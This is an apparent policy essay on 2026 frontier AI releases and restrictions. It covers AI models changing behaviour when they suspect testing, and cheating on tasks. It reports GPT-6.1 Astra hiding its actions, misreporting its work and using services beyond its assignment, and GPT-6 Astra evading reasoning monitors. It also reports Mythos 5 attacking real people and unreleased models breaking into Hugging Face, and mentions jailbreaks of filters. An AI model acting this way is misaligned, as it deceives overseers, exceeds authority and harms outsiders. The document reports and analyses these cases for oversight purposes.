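A model may also behave differently because it thinks someone is testing it. AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The figure does not show how often the model believed it was being tested, or how often considering the possibility changed its behavior.

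The figure was part of a broader AISI study of how well people can oversee AI systems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they expected.

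When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, its investigators examined the model's internal workings for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. They gave 43% of the test transcripts a high score for this, compared with 36% or less for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse. Readers therefore cannot tell how much to discount the model's good results.

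A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, a related model, suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one unusually obvious trap, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

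Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real.

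Most of these findings concern how models tend to behave, not whether they could help someone make a pathogen. A model could undermine a capability threshold more directly by deliberately doing badly on a test, which is known as sandbagging. None of these four studies shows a model hiding biological knowledge in this way. But developers increasingly use evidence of good behaviour to justify a release, and that evidence is weaker if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

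### Who can compel a developer

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Under the Act, the European Commission can also fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Unlike drug companies, however, developers do not need approval before release, so regulators would normally have to find a problem and act on it themselves. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but does not say what that means in practice.

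California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. This makes voluntary promises enforceable once a company has written them down, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

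The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) with the president on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Britain has not claimed the power to compel developers either. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, though its work could later inform formal standards.

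Outside assessors have recently gained more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses the model internally, and many depend on how well the company monitors it. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It stands to gain from such arrangements, but its argument fits the AISI incident, which happened during testing rather than after a release.

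In October 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot stop them from publishing. The next month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

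The assessors can now see more of the evidence before a decision and tell the public if they disagree. Their announced powers concern access and publication, so a developer could read a critical report and release the model anyway. Anthropic could do the same after the outside reviews that its own policy requires. Those reviews are compulsory in only two cases. The first is when a Risk Report covers a model that has reached the automated research threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, asks for a review. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do with the model.

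## Models held back in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. In late September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both developers gave their own test results as the reason. But Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public after 63 days, and OpenAI released a successor to its cancelled model after 50.

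### What Anthropic found

Anthropic built Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, but its skill at programming also made it very good at breaking into software. In tests, it found flaws unknown to the software's developers and worked out how to exploit them, mostly without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

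The company feared that criminals or hostile governments with such a model could attack software faster than its maintainers could repair it. It also expected other developers to have similar models soon.

Early in training, Anthropic staff suspected that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting employees use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February, the day Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Six weeks later, the company gave a limited group of partners access to the model for cybersecurity work only.

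Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview states in a footnote that the decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research and the risk that the model would act against its developers' intentions. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, though it was less confident about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. The hacking results appear in a separate chapter.

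Anthropic's firmest refusal to release a model was therefore its executives' choice, not a result of the thresholds it had spent years refining. No rule required them to hold the model back, and they deserve credit for doing so. But no rule determined when the restriction would end either. Anthropic said it hoped to release models of this class once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse, and it would decide for itself when it had them.

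### What the delay bought

The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

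By the day of the announcement, maintainers had patched the OpenBSD flaw and two other flaws that Anthropic described. For many others, Anthropic published only a hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had found without revealing the flaw in the meantime.

It is harder to tell how much of the work was finished by June. Anthropic had promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, but it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic did not say in the launch announcement how many of the flaws the partners had fixed. It based its case for release on the new safeguards.

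According to Anthropic, those safeguards rely on classifiers, as the ASL-3 protections do. The classifiers screen for requests involving hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable 5's answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Partners could use the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, without the hacking filters.

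Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and did not find one. AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests, and expected this to annoy users.

The safeguards are the better-documented benefit of the delay. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. It would have had less reason to do so if it had already released the model without them or decided never to release it.

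The partners had only a short head start. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of its simulated attacks in full (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The public could already use GPT-5.5 by the June dispute over Fable 5. GPT-5.5's result suggests that a longer delay by Anthropic alone would have provided less and less protection, although two models that complete the same simulation are not necessarily equally dangerous.

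### Marketing or a shortage of computing power?

Anthropic may have had other reasons to withhold Mythos Preview. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who accused the company of describing its product "as a munition in every press release" and calling that a brand. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, had earlier accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it.

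Anthropic probably welcomed the publicity, but it did not invent the danger. Maintainers patched real flaws, and AISI tested the model independently. Anthropic also gave up the revenue from a general release and paid for its partners' use. The accusation is more plausible as a criticism of how the company talked about the model than as an explanation of why it held the model back.

A shortage of computing power is harder to dismiss. After the free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. The difference suggests, though it doesn't prove, that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. Even in June, Anthropic included Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, and said it would extend this if capacity allowed.

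But a company short of computers can charge more or limit how much each customer uses, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, without restricting customers to defensive security work. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched in June, are the same model and cost the same. Anthropic sold the version with hacking filters to everyone and the version without them only to selected partners. Fear of misuse can explain that difference in access, but a shortage of computers cannot.

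The comparison does not settle what happened in April, when the model was different and more expensive. Limited capacity may have made it easier for Anthropic to wait, or made the wait longer. The hacking results still best explain who received access and what they could do with it.

### The export-control order

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known American use of export controls of this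 kind.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the jailbreak method was narrow and gave access to no capabilities that other public models lacked. If a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the company wrote, developers could hardly release anything. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. The letter it received had not explained the security concern in any detail.

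Anthropic had a lot at stake, since it had just filed to go public, but its technical argument still looks fairly strong. The company later reported that several weaker models, including some of its own, had reproduced the results in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

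The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks.

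This restraint came after release. Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable, and government testers had helped look for them in the preceding weeks, so everyone expected the filters to fail occasionally. But Anthropic's assessment had left open how serious a failure would have to be before someone withdrew the model, and nobody had agreed on a threshold in advance. Anthropic began drafting a scale for rating severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others only after the order.

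The order was also poorly suited to the problem. An American could have used the same method as a foreigner, and the suspension took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it for defence. A drug regulator that doubts a product can ask for a particular study and say what result would satisfy it, but the letter Anthropic received set no such standard.

Politics may have contributed too. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former member of the administration, said he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme concern about national security. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which is some evidence that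 the concern was national security. But the government made that request before a wide release, whereas it gave Anthropic an order after one.

### OpenAI slows one model and cancels the next

OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it told reporters that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. It expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). On 18 August it said it was pausing some work on models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough and that it did not need to slow down (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)).

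OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown, and confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the protections it had added, such as monitoring the model for harmful actions whenever it used outside tools. This was a fairly conventional use of a capability threshold, because the company found a dangerous ability and added safeguards before releasing the model.

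OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and could have announced it at a conference on 29 September, but cancelled the release on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), an account of that interview, reports that the model more often hid what it had or had not done during a task, and that it also used outside services and took actions beyond its assignment without asking permission. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it kept to what users had authorised and how it reported its actions.

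These tests measured behaviour, not dangerous capability. A developer can filter requests from people who want to misuse a capable model, but a filter is much less useful when the user asks for something ordinary and the model does something else. For example, an office worker might ask the model to tidy a shared folder, and it might delete a colleague's files and report that everything went well. The request contains nothing to block, so the developer has to change the model or monitor everything it does.

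There is good evidence that the tests caused OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though it comes mainly from OpenAI. The company had a launch planned, and the official responsible cited specific test results as the reason for dropping it. Less than four weeks earlier, the company had released GPT-6 Astra, which did better on the same kinds of test.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra also cost OpenAI less than it might seem. Customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so releasing it might have harmed the business as well as users. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. By contrast, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview kept back an ability that many customers would have paid for.

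### What had improved by November

GPT-6 Astra set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks taken from the company's programming work, monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor. It was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

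OpenAI released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). It also came with stricter limits on hacking, which OpenAI warned could interfere with some legitimate security research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026).

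The improvement in behaviour is less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, sets out OpenAI's main findings:

| Property | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as intended | Similar |
| Reporting on its work | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |
| Signs that it suspected a test | More |
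| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better at it in some tests |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Some losses, after which OpenAI made it refuse more high-risk requests |

These comparisons are all with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra stayed within its instructions about as well as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had probably fixed one of the two faults. The other fault was dishonest reporting, and GPT-6.2 Astra was still somewhat less honest in its reports than the model customers already had.

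OpenAI seems to have asked whether each new model behaved about as well as the last one. That rule is easy to apply and stops a developer from releasing a model that is plainly worse, but it does not show that the last model was safe enough. Mowshowitz, who thought GPT-6 Astra was already badly aligned, argues that equal scores can hide a decline, because more capable models take on harder work and are better at recognising tests. His point about harder work holds even if GPT-6 Astra was well aligned, since an agent trusted with a company's accounts can do more damage than one that drafts emails, even at the same error rate.

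The cancellation did not end the GPT-6.1 series either. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. The shared version number does not show how closely Terra was related to the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

### How long before others catch up

Counting from the day each restriction became public, the four lasted between 19 and 63 days:

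| Model | Who restricted it | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April | 9 June, with the release of Fable 5 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | US government | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7 August | 3 September | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | 28 September | 17 November, with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra | 50 |

The value of a delay this long depends on how soon someone else offers the same ability without safeguards. The most likely source is an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

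Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones at hacking. Counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, that lag would end between early October and early November. Anthropic's 63 days covered about a third of it. For the remaining four or five months, the public could use this class of model only through a company that screened requests. After that, an attacker could expect to download a comparable model.

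The estimate describes a general gap and does not show when any particular ability will arrive. The gap also varies by subject. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed models in overall performance. Anthropic's filter against distillation could widen the gap if it makes Fable 5 harder to copy.

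A two-month delay made sense on these figures, because Anthropic still controlled access to the ability and the partners could use the time. A year's delay would have protected far less unless open-weight developers had also held back. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had the same weakness.

The lag matters much less for GPT-6.1 Astra because, as with Bard, the people at risk are those who rely on the model. OpenAI would have had the same reason to cancel even if every rival had released a worse model.

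### Use inside the company

Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos Preview for 105 days when the public received Fable 5. The company acknowledged in the system card that it found some problems in its safety processes only after internal use had begun. Early versions of the model also took reckless actions on rare occasions. The 24-hour review was more than earlier models had received, but it did not prevent this.

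*OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026) reports that OpenAI will keep using the cancelled model's base model for research. The article is a brief summary of a Wall Street Journal report, so the details are uncertain. Research on the failure is a sensible use, since the company has to find out what went wrong, but it means that cancelling the release did not remove the model from OpenAI's computers.

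Unreleased models can harm outsiders. OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). Withholding the unnamed model from sale would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI responded by isolating its testing environments more thoroughly.

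By November some employees doubted that their companies could safely release the next generation of models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

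The sources were anonymous, and Mills does not say what share of employees agreed with them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

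Anthropic's reply is correct but incomplete. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, which was the main danger with Mythos Preview. It gives much less protection against a model that acts without permission, as OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra did, because employees give such a model access to code and computers that few customers could offer. A company can also build its next model faster by having the current one write software and run experiments. Withholding a release loses sales, but restricting internal use would slow the research that a developer needs to keep up with its rivals.

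The two companies have begun to restrict internal use, so far mostly by attaching conditions. The strongest example is OpenAI's pause in August, which stopped some internal work on GPT-6 Astra before release. OpenAI now requires models of that class to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use them. Its own staff run that evaluation, as Anthropic's staff did for Mythos Preview.

### A finding published without its method

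The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, disclosed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their unreleased models had helped find these weaknesses. The companies told the US government before announcing the findings publicly. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding the methods.

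The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the American government had briefed, confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

Here the companies held back knowledge rather than a product. Filters would help little once the method was public, because anyone who understood the mathematics could use it without the model. Announcing that a weakness exists gives banks and governments a reason to replace old systems sooner, but other researchers also learn from it that there is something to find. York thought Soviet physicists had learned this from the Mike test.

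The secret may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently at about the same time, so a third could too, and it might not tell anyone. Replacing cryptography across the internet is slow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew of the problem before almost everyone else, don't expect to finish replacing their own until 2027.
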